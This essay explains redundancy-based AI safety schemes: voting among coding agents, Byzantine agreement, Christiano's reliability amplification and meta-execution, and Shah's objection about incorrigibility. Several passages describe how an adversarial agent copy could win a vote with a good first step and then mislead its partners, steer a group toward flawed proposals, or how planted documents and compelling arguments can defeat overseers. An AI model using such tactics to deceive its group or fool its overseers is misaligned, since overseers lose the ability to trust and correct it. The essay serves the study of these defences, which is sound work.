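Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still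 reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have had about 0.3 failures per million inputs. Voting removed two-thirds of the failures, whereas the simple theory predicts more than 99.9%. Copies of a single model probably have even more in common than these 48 programs.

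### Faults that an adversary places

With three copies of each of 1,111 nodes, two faults placed at random hit copies of the same node only about 0.06% of the time. But an adversary who can corrupt any two calls would choose two copies of the root.

With a trusted voter, 2f + 1 copies of a node are enough to withstand f corrupted ones, provided the f + 1 honest copies all give the same right answer and so outvote the rest. With only 2f copies, the vote could tie. If the adversary can choose which calls to corrupt, every node needs this protection, so withstanding ten corrupted calls anywhere in the 1,111-node tree takes 21 copies of each node, or 23,331 calls.

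Voting rules that work well against accidental errors may be unsafe against corrupted copies. McAllister and colleagues note that when there are many possible outputs and programs fail independently, an answer can be accepted once two programs give it, since independent mistakes rarely coincide. But two corrupted copies can easily give the same wrong answer.

Without a trusted voter, the copies have to reach agreement among themselves, even though a corrupted copy can give different answers to different others. This is the problem of Byzantine agreement. Suppose node A sends its recommendation to nodes B and C. B received "tram" from A, but C reports that A sent "buses". B cannot tell whether A sent two different answers or C is misreporting. If C is corrupted, B should follow A and choose the tram. But if A is corrupted, C is in the same position as B with the answers reversed, so it chooses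 the buses. The two honest nodes then disagree, so three nodes cannot withstand even one corrupted member.

A fourth node provides another report of what A said. If A is honest and C lies, B now has two reports of "tram" against one of "buses". If A lies, the other three can exchange what they heard and take the same majority. In general, agreement despite f corrupted nodes requires at least 3f + 1 nodes in total. A decomposition tree can often avoid needing the extra nodes by writing every subanswer to a shared record that nodes can read but not alter, so that A can't give B and C different answers.

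These bounds help only if something limits f, and copying a node does not limit it. A planted document that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others that read it. Copies may fail together on only 1 in 10,000 ordinary questions, but they can fail together on nearly all the questions an adversary picks.

### Questions with many acceptable answers

Voting works best when a question has one right answer and every copy writes it the same way. The node that estimates the tram's construction cost returns a number, and if the copies' numbers differ slightly, taking the median works much like a majority vote. A question such as "What are the main risks of the tram?" has many good answers, which can split the vote. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable but fall evenly into 20 different versions, each with 4.5% of the votes. If the other 10% all make the same mistake, the mistake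 is the most common answer and wins.

Meyerson and colleagues counted only exact matches, but suggest that a model could group answers that mean the same thing. This would make the voter fallible again, and it wouldn't help when good answers differ in substance. When nodes split a question differently, their subquestions don't correspond, so their results can't be compared until the branches rejoin.

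One alternative is to vote on whether a single proposed answer is acceptable, so that good answers don't have to match each other. In Watts and Sokol (2026), *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, one model proposes an answer, several checkers approve or reject it, and the model tries again if too few approve. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially with the amount of computation, as long as some good answer is more likely to be approved than every bad one.

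They tested this method with older OpenAI models and six checkers on two prompts known to cause trouble. When a user insisted on a false solution to a mathematics problem, the rate of wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%. Leaks of a secret password fell from 22% to 3.2%, but a calculation that treated all bad answers as equally easy to detect had predicted 2.2%. It was too optimistic because some bad answers are approved more often than others, and repeated proposals give those answers more chances to be accepted. If the most convincing answer is a bad one, stricter voting favors it over the good ones, just as extra votes favor the wrong answer when p is below one half. Christiano's reliability amplification differs more from vote counting because its copies deliberate before they settle on an answer.

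## Reliability amplification for rare random failures

Christiano proposed this kind of deliberation in October 2016 as a partner to capability amplification. *Reliability amplification* combines copies of an agent to make a rare random failure even rarer. If it works, he considered capability amplification a plausible route to aligned systems. If it doesn't, he thought cascading failures could defeat any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones. His case for the design includes no experiments.

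Christiano starts from the one-round example in CeSIA's textbook, in which a 1% failure rate becomes 9.6% when a stronger agent combines ten decisions. He rounds this up to 10%. Reliability amplification has to bring the failure rate back down before the next round multiplies it again.

### What "ε-close to benign" means

A *policy* is a rule for how an agent behaves on every input it might receive. Christiano treats an agent as a distribution over policies, so running the agent means drawing one policy at random. The agent is *ε-close to benign* if its distribution is within total variation distance ε of some distribution that contains only benign policies. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An agent that is 0.01-close to benign is therefore at most one percentage point more likely to do any particular harmful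 thing than some benign agent.

Christiano also gives a simpler picture, which he calls crude, where the draw produces an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. This is a worst-case assumption, because a bad draw could do less harm. In earlier sections ε was the chance of any mistake, but here it is only the chance of a bad draw, and an aligned agent can still get the tram's construction cost wrong.

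Given an agent A that is ε-close to benign, the task is to build an agent A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, with δ much smaller than ε. A⁺ can call A any number of times and use any other available resources, within a time limit such as a day. Without the requirement of similar capability, the task would be trivial, since an agent that refuses every request never does anything harmful.

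### Deliberation and the approval vote

For a single decision, Christiano samples three agents from the distribution. They talk for a while, and then each proposes an action. They then hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve any number of the three proposals. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Approval voting suits questions with many good answers, such as the one about the tram's main risks. Two aligned agents that write different good lists can each approve both lists, so each good list gets two votes, while an adversary's list gets only the adversary's own vote.

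How well this works depends on how many of the three agents are adversarial:

- **None.** The three proposals are all aligned, so the chosen action is too.
- **One.** This happens with probability 3ε(1 − ε)², or about 2.9% when ε is 1%. The outcome depends on whether the two aligned agents can recognize the bad proposal.
- **Two or three.** Christiano treats these cases as lost. Their combined probability is 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%.

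If q is the chance that the bad proposal wins against two aligned agents, the failure rate after deliberation is

3ε(1 − ε)²·q + 3ε² − 2ε³.

If the agents picked at random, q would be one third and the first term would be close to ε, so three agents would do no better than one. If the aligned agents always spotted the bad proposal, q would be zero and the failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.03%, the same as for a majority vote on a question with one right answer. Christiano hopes for a result between these two. He argues that any non-negligible advantage over chance in recognizing good actions, or in recognizing each other, would reduce the failure rate by a non-negligible amount.

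A simple model of the vote suggests that it helps only when aligned agents are at least 1.9 to 2.4 times as likely to approve a good proposal as a bad one, depending on how often they approve good ones. The model assumes that every agent approves its own proposal and that the adversary approves nothing else. If each aligned agent independently approves the other good proposal 90% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, the bad proposal wins about 8% of the time, and the failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.26%. But if those figures are 70% and 40%, the bad proposal wins 39% of the time, which is worse than picking at random. This can happen because two other agents can approve the bad proposal, while only one other agent can approve each good proposal.

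Results about large electorates are more encouraging. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is right more often than not. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) credits Everaere and colleagues with extending the theorem to approval voting, on the assumption that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one. Karge and Rudolph (2022) allow voters of different competence, including some malicious ones. They calculate how many voters are enough for a given level of confidence and show that the part of the theorem about groups of limited size can fail in their setting. But their voters try to identify a single true state of the world, whereas Christiano's agents choose among proposals they wrote themselves, one of which may come from an adversary.

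Repeating the procedure can compound a modest improvement into a large one. With q at 20%, each deliberation multiplies a small failure rate by about 0.6. Ten layers, each a vote among three results from the layer below, would reduce a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 6 in a million. A single decision would then require 3¹⁰, or 59,049, draws of the original agent.

### Why sequences of decisions are harder

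Most useful work involves many decisions that depend on one another. Christiano points out that holding a new vote for each action can fail even when all three agents behave well at the first step.

Suppose the agents have a month to advise the city on its transit plan. The first agent proposes to start by studying what comparable cities eventually paid, the second by commissioning an engineering estimate, and the third by surveying passengers. Each first step is part of a larger plan that exists only in the memory of the agent that proposed it. If the vote selects the first agent's step, the group depends on that agent, because the other two don't know how it planned to use the results and can't take over if it fails.

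An adversarial agent could exploit this by proposing an excellent first step, winning the vote on merit, and misleading the others once they depend on its plan. Votes on later steps would give little protection, because the aligned agents would be judging parts of a plan they don't understand.

Christiano's answer is a *consensus state*. The agents would have to be able to develop a shared version of any private plan or understanding that a single agent could develop, and the shared version would have to serve the same purpose. For example, the three transit advisers might write one plan together, with the reason for each step, before anyone requested the accounts. If one of them then failed, the other two could continue from the shared plan. A weaker condition would also be enough: only pairs of agents share a state, and the third can arbitrate between them if one later fails.

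This is a strong requirement. An experienced engineer may distrust a cost estimate but be unable to explain why to colleagues, and an agent's most useful ideas could be just as hard to share. The transit advisers would also have to agree on one plan when several are good, and update it as new information arrives.

Christiano added the approval vote to the code for ALBA, his early version of the amplification scheme. The vote runs just before the HCH step. He then moved one issue on the project's list from "FIXME: will fail" to "TODO: needs improvement".

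### Where deliberation differs from ordinary redundancy

Christiano says his scheme is considerably more subtle than running a computation three times and taking the majority result. He says a literal formal version of the reliability amplification problem would be impossible to solve, and gives three complications that account for much of the difficulty.

**Building consensus.** A question may have no single correct answer for the agents to agree on. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where an agent picks among the 100 at random. Each answer comes up 1% of the time, so counting answers can't identify the bad one, however many copies of the agent run. The failure rate can fall below 1% only if the agents can judge the proposed answers. If agents with different good answers can't recognize each other's as good, they can't tell the bad answer from the rest.

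Reliability amplification also requires agents of roughly equal ability. Christiano gives the example of an agent that is usually a friendly human but has an ε chance of being a malicious superintelligence. In a group of two humans and one superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence over the outcome, even when it is wrong. He thinks any scheme for this probably needs roughly equal agents.

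A much smarter adversary can do harm even if its own proposal never wins, because it can influence the choice between the two aligned proposals. Suppose each aligned proposal has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that only the adversary can see. Without interference, the chosen proposal is flawed 5% of the time. An adversary that can steer the group toward a flawed proposal whenever there is one raises this to 9.75%. If ε is 1%, a lone adversary is present about 2.9% of the time, so its influence adds about 0.14 percentage points to the overall rate of bad outcomes. That is nearly five times the 0.03% from groups with two or three adversaries. Aligned agents as capable as the adversary could counteract this influence by choosing the better proposal, but less capable agents can't correct for flaws they don't see.

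The condition is easier to meet when all three agents are runs of one trained model, since a bad draw then has much the same abilities as a good one. But the definition of ε-close allows the adversarial part of the mixture to be any policy, which is one reason the problem can't be solved as stated.

Deliberation takes time away from each agent's own work, whereas running a program three times uses three times as much computation but leaves each run unchanged. If an agent has a day and spends half of it criticizing the other proposals and defending its own, it has only half a day to think about what to propose. Christiano says it isn't clear whether the scheme can make up for the lost time.

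### The balance between reliability and capability

The lost thinking time means that deliberation makes an agent more reliable but less capable. Capability amplification has the opposite effect on both counts. Christiano hopes that alternating the two can improve both, and he gives a condition for this. Let deliberation cut the failure rate by a factor R and reduce capability by Δ, and let a round of capability amplification raise the failure rate by a factor R′ and increase capability by Δ′. The combination makes progress if

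Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

Christiano's condition contains logarithms because failure rates multiply from round to round, while gains and losses in capability add. One round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′, and it takes log R′/log R deliberations to undo this. Those deliberations lower capability by Δ·log R′/log R. If this loss is smaller than the gain Δ′, the agent ends up more capable and just as reliable. Rearranging that inequality gives the condition.

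Suppose a round of capability amplification adds 5 points on some scale of capability and combines ten calls, any of which spoils the result if it fails, so R′ is about 10. Suppose also that each deliberation lowers capability by 2 points. If a deliberation cuts the failure rate to a third, undoing the tenfold increase takes about 2.1 deliberations on average and loses 4.2 points, which leaves a gain of 0.8 points per round. If a deliberation only halves the failure rate, undoing the increase takes 3.3 deliberations and loses 6.6 points, so the agent ends each round 1.6 points lower. The agent breaks even when R, the factor by which a deliberation reduces the failure rate, is about 2.5. In the three-agent vote, R is close to 1/(3q) when failures are rare, where q is the probability that a lone adversary's proposal wins, so q would have to be less than about 13% for the agent to gain capability.

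These figures are invented, and Christiano doesn't say how to measure capability in points. He calls the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". The combined procedure would also have to be efficient enough to provide rewards during training.

Lowering R′ would help as much as raising R. If a failed call spoils the combined result only 20% of the time, R′ falls from 10 to about 2, and one deliberation that halves the failure rate is enough. That leaves a gain of 3 points per round under the same assumptions. A capability amplification procedure that didn't reduce reliability would need no separate deliberation step. Christiano argues that designing such a procedure is strictly harder than solving reliability amplification alone, so he prefers to treat them as two problems.

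#### Squaring the failure rate or dividing it

The condition above assumes that deliberation cuts failures by a fixed factor. In the best case, two aligned agents always reach the correct consensus, and the failure rate falls from ε to about 3ε². The advantage then grows as ε gets smaller, and Christiano thinks the combination is almost guaranteed to work if ε starts small enough.

Suppose one deliberation loses as much capability as three rounds of capability amplification gain. Following it with four rounds makes the agent more capable overall, but those rounds multiply its failure rate by 10,000. If the failure rate starts at 1 in a million, the deliberation lowers it to 3 in a trillion and the four rounds raise it to 3 in 100 million, so the agent ends up both more capable and more reliable. If the rate starts at 1 in 10,000, the same sequence raises it to about 3 in 10,000. The sequence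 improves reliability only when the starting rate is below about 1 in 30,000.

Christiano thinks a reduction by a constant factor is more likely in practice than the best case, because aligned agents will sometimes fail to agree or to recognize a bad proposal. The table uses the failure formula for the three-agent vote to show how many times rarer failures become after one deliberation.

| Chance that a lone adversary's proposal wins (q) | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% | ε = 1 in a million |
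|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 times | 3,300 times | 330,000 times |
| 1% | 17 times | 33 times | 33 times |
| 8% | 4 times | 4 times | 4 times |

Once failures are rare, even a 1% chance of missing a lone adversary removes most of the benefit of squaring. When ε is one in a million, groups with two adversaries almost never occur, so nearly all failures come from lone adversaries that the rest of the group missed. A better starting agent then no longer makes deliberation more effective, and progress depends entirely on whether the balance condition holds.

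Christiano also notes that the reliability of the human and of the learning procedure sets a lower bound on the failure rate, and that no amount of deliberation can remove this bound.

### When the overseer only gives rewards

Christiano considers reliability amplification necessary if distillation works by imitation, alone or combined with reinforcement learning. A faithful imitator also copies the overseer's failures. He argues that pure reinforcement learning is different when the overseer only rates the agent's actions, because the agent learns to choose actions with a high average rating, and a rare faulty rating barely changes that average.

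Suppose the overseer normally rates a good transit plan 0.9 and a disastrous one 0. In 1% of cases it fails, rating the good plan 0 and the disastrous one 1. The good plan still averages 0.89 and the disastrous one 0.01, so an agent that maximizes its average rating will choose the good plan every time. An imitator trained on the overseer's own choices would pick the disastrous plan 1% of the time. In Christiano's terms, an overseer that fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01, which isn't enough to make a highly undesirable action attractive.

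This protection covers large differences in ratings but not small ones. If the overseer normally rates two plans at 0.900 and 0.895, a 1% failure rate could reverse their order. Christiano also notes that training may not find the best policy exactly, so a trained agent might still make bad decisions at some small rate. Capability amplification could then multiply that rate until it was too high.

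The argument also assumes that the overseer's failures are unrelated to the action it is rating. If a plan fooled the overseer every time, that plan would receive an average rating of 1, and reinforcement learning would teach the agent to choose it.

### Shah's objection

The vote among three agents relies on the same assumption. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, commented that the proposal seems to require a small probability of failure on every input, and that it would make matters worse on questions where the agent is very likely to fail. If each agent fails on a question 60% of the time, two or more of the three fail about 65% of the time, and a second layer of deliberation raises this to about 72%.

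Christiano agreed that the scheme needs this assumption. He replied that a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs, and that security amplification deals with the separate case of a policy that fails on a small fraction of them. The definition excludes Shah's example, because an agent that fails 60% of the time on even one question can't be ε-close to benign for any ε below 0.6. Because ε limits the failure rate on every question, it is much harder to estimate than an average error rate. An agent could fail on fewer than one question in a million on average and still have an ε close to 1 because it almost always fails on a single question.

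Shah had anticipated part of this reply. He suggested that reliability amplification was really meant to make the agent less likely to become incorrigible. He saw incorrigibility as a property of the agent's motivations, not of the question it receives. He reasoned that if any part of a deliberation is incorrigible, its output is too, which would explain why failures multiply as the tree grows.

Given this interpretation, Shah asked why an agent would become incorrigible at random, all at once and regardless of the input. It seems more natural that certain inputs would almost always cause it. One possible answer was that the first agent handles such small inputs that it is always corrigible, and that amplification preserves this. But then he could not see why there would be any chance of failure left to reduce. Christiano did not say in his reply where random incorrigibility might come from,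 and Shah wrote in his newsletter a week later that he was still confused.

A failure may be random because a human overseer has a bad day, or because a language model that chooses its words partly at random occasionally starts down a harmful line of reasoning that it would avoid on most runs. Three separate runs are a real safeguard against such failures, because the other two will probably go differently. Training itself could also be the random step and occasionally produce a malign model. Running that model three times would give three malign agents, so the vote would have to be among three separately trained models. Even those might share flaws if they learned from the same data, just as the student programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes while working separately.

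Shah also asked whether perfect techniques for improving an agent's worst-case behavior would make reliability amplification unnecessary. By his own account of the scheme, they would, because the agent would have no rare failures left for voting to correct. If the techniques are imperfect, deliberation is still a useful second safeguard against failures that vary from run to run, but not against a question that misleads nearly every copy of the agent.

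## Meta-execution and security amplification against harmful inputs

Some inputs mislead every copy of an agent. Christiano's example is a clever argument that convinces him to sabotage the group he is working with. If ten copies of him read it, the group has ten saboteurs. He calls such an input an *attack*, meaning a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. Complicated systems usually have many security holes, and he expects the same of human judgment, which could be compromised by trickery, threats or bugs in the software that collects it.

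A model trained to imitate a person inherits these weaknesses, and a model trained to win the person's approval may even search for them. A model that searches a million transit plans for the one its overseer likes best is much more likely to find a plan that fools the overseer than a model that compares three.

### What security amplification is meant to do

In October 2016, Christiano described the problem of *security amplification*, which is to use a policy A, along with any other available tools, to build a significantly more secure policy A⁺. A policy is more secure when it is harder to find an input on which it behaves badly. Christiano roughly defines behaving badly as failing to do even approximately what people want.

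He prefers this definition to counting bad inputs. Suppose an agent fails on one question in a trillion. An attacker who can only try questions at random needs about a trillion attempts, but an attacker who can work out the agent's weakness from its training data may need only one.

"Significantly" means that each round should multiply the difficulty of an attack. If an attack takes a day to find, twenty rounds that each add a day raise the time to three weeks, while twenty rounds that each double it raise the time to about 2,900 years. An attack may be easy for one person to find and hard for another, so difficulty isn't a single number, and Christiano asks only that some reasonable measure of it rise this way.

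The starting agent must already be fairly secure. He thinks the method probably can't help an agent that often fails on random inputs. He considers humans secure enough to start from, because other humans can't reliably exploit them. The method would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, and distillation could add new ones in every round. It also wouldn't protect an overseer from the model it is training, because distillation already depends on good oversight.

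### How meta-execution works

Christiano proposed *meta-execution* for this purpose. Many copies of an agent carry out a decision process in small steps, and no copy makes a whole decision. At each step, a copy answers a question of the form "What should happen next?"

The basic unit is a *message*, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. An agent that reads a message sees the text, with the pointers shown as labels such as [red] and [blue], but not what they point to. A report of any length can therefore be a tree of short messages. The process starts with a message like "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where [red] points to the system's memory and [blue] to the new input.

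An agent can do four things:

- look at a message that one of its pointers leads to;
- create a new agent and receive a pointer to it;
- send a message to an agent and see the reply;
- reply to whoever asked the question, which ends its own work.

Messages can contain pointers, so an agent can pass on a report that it has never read.

Messages and agents never change after they are created. If someone asks for the list [purple] in sorted order, the reply is a new list, [black], and [purple] stays the same. When an agent answers a question, the system keeps both the original agent, which has no memory of the exchange, and a new one that remembers it. The sender can ask either one its next question. Christiano chose this design because if agents could edit shared messages, each would need to know how the others were using them. The design also prevents a corrupted agent from rewriting a message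 that others rely on, although the agent can still send misleading replies.

Each agent also has a budget of operations, and the first agent might start with a billion. Looking at a message or sending one uses one operation, and the sender must give the recipient part of its remaining budget. An agent with 100 operations that sends a question along with 30 of them keeps 69. If the recipient uses 12, it can return the other 18, which leaves the sender with 87. An agent that runs out must reply immediately, though its reply can be a request for more. An attacker could therefore waste the budget but couldn't make the tree grow forever.

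### A question traced through the system

Suppose someone types "Will the tram cost more to build than the buses?" In this simplified trace, as in Christiano's examples, a separate agent reads each word.

| Agent | What it sees | What it doesn't see | What it replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" | Any word of the question | "Output [answer]" |
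| Sentence agent | "What does the sentence with words [blue] ask?" and short descriptions of the words | The words themselves | "Whether [p] is greater than [q]" |
| Word agent | "tram" | The rest of the sentence | "A noun that names [t]" |
| Comparison agent | "Is [p] greater than [q]?", then 900 and 300 | That the numbers are costs | "Yes" |
| Cost agent | "What is the building cost of [t] in records [r]?" | Which design [t] is, or why anyone is asking | "900" |

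The first agent asks the sentence agent what the input means. The sentence agent asks the word agents about grammar and meaning, then returns a message with pointers to "the cost of building [t]" and "the cost of building [u]". The first agent passes these pointers to the comparison agent, which gets the two figures from separate cost agents. The cost agents have other agents search the records piece by piece. At the end, the system has to turn a message into a string of characters. It asks for the first character, then the next, and can reduce each of these questions to yes-or-no questions. If a reply is neither "yes" nor "no", it asks again.

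Only the word agents and the agents searching the records read text from outside the system, and they see very little of it at a time. The rest read only messages from other agents. But this narrow view also makes wrong figures harder to catch. If the records list $900 million for a tram that will cost $1.9 billion, the comparison agent can't notice that the figure is suspiciously low, because it isn't told that the number is about a tram.

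The sentence in the trace is easy because an agent already knows what the words mean. *Amplification Discussion Notes* records a conversation in which Andreas Stuhlmüller, of the research group Ought, asked Christiano about the command "Gyre a farbled bleg." Christiano suggested asking what each word means, then which idioms and grammatical constructions the sentence contains. Each answer would be a large tree. The tree for "gyre" might cover what can gyre, what counts as having gyred and why someone might want it done, most of which would be irrelevant to the command. Agents could look up definitions, or propose their own and test them against examples of the word in use.

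### Why a group might be harder to attack than its members

Only a few agents read outside text. What the others see depends on both the original input and the choices of the agents that processed it. These agents try to avoid writing anything that would make one of them fail. The attacker controls the input but not their choices, so Christiano hopes that attacking the group takes extra work.

He gave a more formal version of this argument in 2018. Suppose every question has a measurable complexity k. Let k⁰ be the level below which questions are too simple to split, and let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single agent. The argument requires kᴬ to be higher than k⁰. A group given a question of complexity kᴬ splits it into simpler ones, which are all safe because no attack has a complexity below kᴬ. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than kᴬ. The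 group can then take the place of the single agent in a larger group, and the simplest attack on that larger group is more complex still.

#### Measuring complexity

To define complexity, Christiano imagines picking a question at random by some mixture of harmless methods. He might write a random string, ask about an event in his life, or keep dividing up the possible questions and flipping a coin to choose a part. Half of the time, he instead picks a random question and then a random subquestion that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, the complexity of Q is

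k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits, and one that comes up once in a billion has about 30. Each additional bit doubles the number of random draws needed to find the question.

The argument therefore needs every split to simplify the question by at least some fixed amount. If every split removes at least 3 bits of complexity, the simplest attack on the group is at least 3 bits more complex than the simplest attack on a member, and finding it by random search takes at least eight times as long. If the reductions shrink from round to round, the difficulty may not grow by the steady factor Christiano wants.

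A subquestion Q′ may come up in answering several different parent questions. Call them Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose each has N subquestions. Half of the time, the random process picks a parent first. It then picks Q′ from the parent's N subquestions with probability 1/N. This gives

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Q′ is simpler than a particular parent Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The inequality guarantees this when µ(Q) is less than 1/(2N) of the sum over all parents. Someone who sees only the subquestion must therefore have less than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing which question it came from. With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. With 1,000 subquestions, each must leave out about 11 bits.

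Pointers help to discard this information. Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", which could come up when someone asks whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If 100 equally likely questions lead to this subquestion, each split 16 ways, the chance of guessing the right parent is 1 in 100. The subquestion is then at least 100/32 (about three) times as likely as its parent, which makes it at least 1.6 bits simpler. If only 20 questions lead to it, it is no longer guaranteed to be simpler, although people might still think of it in other ways.

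Christiano says there is no way this is the right definition and expects a better one. He thinks an important ingredient would be a way of splitting questions that connects any small set of questions to many outside it. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to keep the tree within a small set of unusual questions.

#### What the argument still needs

He lists five requirements:

1. a procedure for splitting questions;
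2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. an argument that every question above k⁰ splits into strictly simpler ones;
4. an argument that every question below k⁰ is safe;
5. an argument that the group is corrigible as long as each member is.

Meta-execution is his candidate for the first, and µ is a provisional answer to the second. The inequality answers part of the third, since it shows when a subquestion is simpler but not that every question can be split into simpler subquestions. The fifth is a separate problem because a group of cooperative agents can be uncooperative as a whole.

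The fourth seems the easiest to test. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce about 2 million. Christiano guesses that people trying to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. A year's work by ten people would then be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, so he considers it easy to test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would be surprised if they contained one that worked on a careful overseer. He feels fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between the two attacks would start to appear.

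Random sampling doesn't cover every simple question, however. A question with a probability of 1 in 100 million has only a 63% chance of appearing in 100 million draws. A complete check would require a list of the permitted questions and people to read them all. At 30 seconds each, 100 million questions would take about 400 person-years, which is expensive but possible.

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calculates how little an agent could read within these limits. A set of 10⁸ inputs corresponds to about 10 words of typical English or 6 pixels of a coarse grayscale image, and a set of 10³⁰ to about 38 words or 24 pixels. He calls an agent with this restriction a *low-bandwidth overseer*, as opposed to a *high-bandwidth overseer*, which has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as it can. Since the low-bandwidth overseer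 only receives inputs from a finite set, a lookup table of the human's answers could replace the human. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

### Three kinds of attack

Christiano also looks for a weakness that a round of security amplification would not make harder to exploit. He considers three candidates and describes his discussion as informal.

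#### A magic phrase

Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Anyone who knew about this flaw could filter out the phrase. Christiano wants a method that works even when nobody knows about it, because attackers may be smarter than the people defending the system.

In meta-execution, a different agent reads each of the three words. The sentence agent might see only that [x] lacks property [y], where [y] leads to "is currently doing [w]". It can work with the meaning without seeing the phrase. But some agent might later put the meaning back into words and happen to choose the same three. Christiano proposes that agents vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't force a particular unusual phrase.

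If there are 50 equally likely ways to express the idea, an agent that puts it into words will produce the fatal phrase 2% of the time. This turns the attack into a random failure, which reliability amplification is meant to handle. But an attacker could make the same idea come up repeatedly. If agents express it in 100 places, the phrase will appear at least once 87% of the time, so the rest of the tree has to withstand a few failed agents. Christiano acknowledges that the phrase is more likely to appear in a longer computation, and he relies on reliability amplification only as long as the phrase remains unlikely overall. If the agent fails on a phrase as common as "one more", he doesn't think the method can help.

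Reading every message word by word would also be very slow, but he expects repeated rounds to reduce the time needed. A thousand-word message can go to agents that handle whole sentences, and earlier rounds will already have made those agents more secure by splitting sentences into words.

#### An unreasonably compelling argument

An argument can also be misleading because of how its steps fit together, so reading the words separately doesn't help. Christiano worries that arguments from systems smarter than humans might persuade people of almost anything. Meta-execution helps only if agents can evaluate an argument in pieces, for example by answering "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without reading all three in full.

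He judges whether an argument should have persuaded someone by asking whether that person, given a full understanding of how they evaluated it, would still think they were right to be convinced. If an argument still seems convincing after agents review a summary of the steps, it could be misleading in two ways. One of the steps might contain the trick, in which case another round of security amplification can split that step further. Or the summary itself might be misleading.

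The second possibility could repeat without end. An attacker might build an argument such that the agent is convinced by the argument, by a summary of it, by a summary of how the agent evaluated that summary, and so on. Christiano calls this a kind of *fixed point*. If one exists, no number of rounds of security amplification can make an attack harder than finding that argument.

He doesn't know what to make of this. He finds it hard to construct a plausible example, and he thinks an argument that survives every level of review may be convincing for reasons the person endorses. But a person can endorse unsound reasons. Suppose the agents treat official budgets as the best evidence of what a tram will cost. An agent that checks the estimate will accept the official figure, and one that reviews the check will agree that it used the right source. The belief would survive any number of reviews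 if all the reviewers shared it. An attacker who knew about it would only need to plant a misleading official document.

Christiano thinks a different failure is much more likely, in which agents cannot evaluate arguments in pieces and have to read them whole. Meta-execution would then offer no protection against this kind of attack.

#### A broken intuition

Some judgments can't be split. Christiano supposes that a person can answer certain questions within twenty seconds but can't explain the answer any further. Most of these answers may be right while a few are badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about simulations and torture might upset someone so much that they give an irrational answer. An attacker would try to make the final decision depend on such a question.

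The agents around the person can still take precautions. They can ask many versions of the question with randomly changed details, look for reasons intuition might be unreliable in this case, compare the answers to a range of similar questions, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several.

Random variation works well if the problem lies in a particular wording. If 10% of the versions trigger the bad reaction, most of the answers will still be sound. If every version triggers it, trying more versions doesn't help, just as voting can't remove failures that all the copies share. Christiano says it isn't clear on what grounds to call such a reaction a vulnerability. This doubt is reasonable for a moral judgment, where there may be no other standard, but much less convincing when the intuition concerns a fact, such as whether an engineer's estimate is honest, because events can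 later prove the intuition wrong.

He thinks experiments can address these questions, since people can act as the agents. Experiments could test whether people judge arguments at least as well in pieces as directly, or whether a group can reach decisions without any member encountering a particular idea, even when an adversary chooses the inputs. He had spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. The experience made him significantly more optimistic about these claims, but he remained ambivalent about whether the method was a practical way to automate programming in the short term.

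### The cost in lost ability

Some human abilities seem to depend on seeing the whole input at once. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, gave the example of translation. A translator learns from many pairs of sentences and can use that knowledge only by translating. Nobody can list everything the translator knows, so it can't be divided among agents that each see one word. The French word *avocat*, for example, can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado". A translator who reads the whole sentence easily chooses the right meaning, but an agent that sees only *avocat* has to know which questions to ask about the other words.

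Christiano proposes to split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. Translations would get worse with each round of amplification, until the agent knew no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. In effect, what he calls an "impoverished overseer", which can respond only to the billion most common questions, would replace the original human. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system learns to use outside sources, including human experts. It would still have to weigh each source's usefulness against the risk that it is misleading.

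*Amplification Discussion Notes* records him making the same point about data in general. If machine learning needs a certain source of data to do a task, amplification has to use that source too, and some sources create safety problems of their own.

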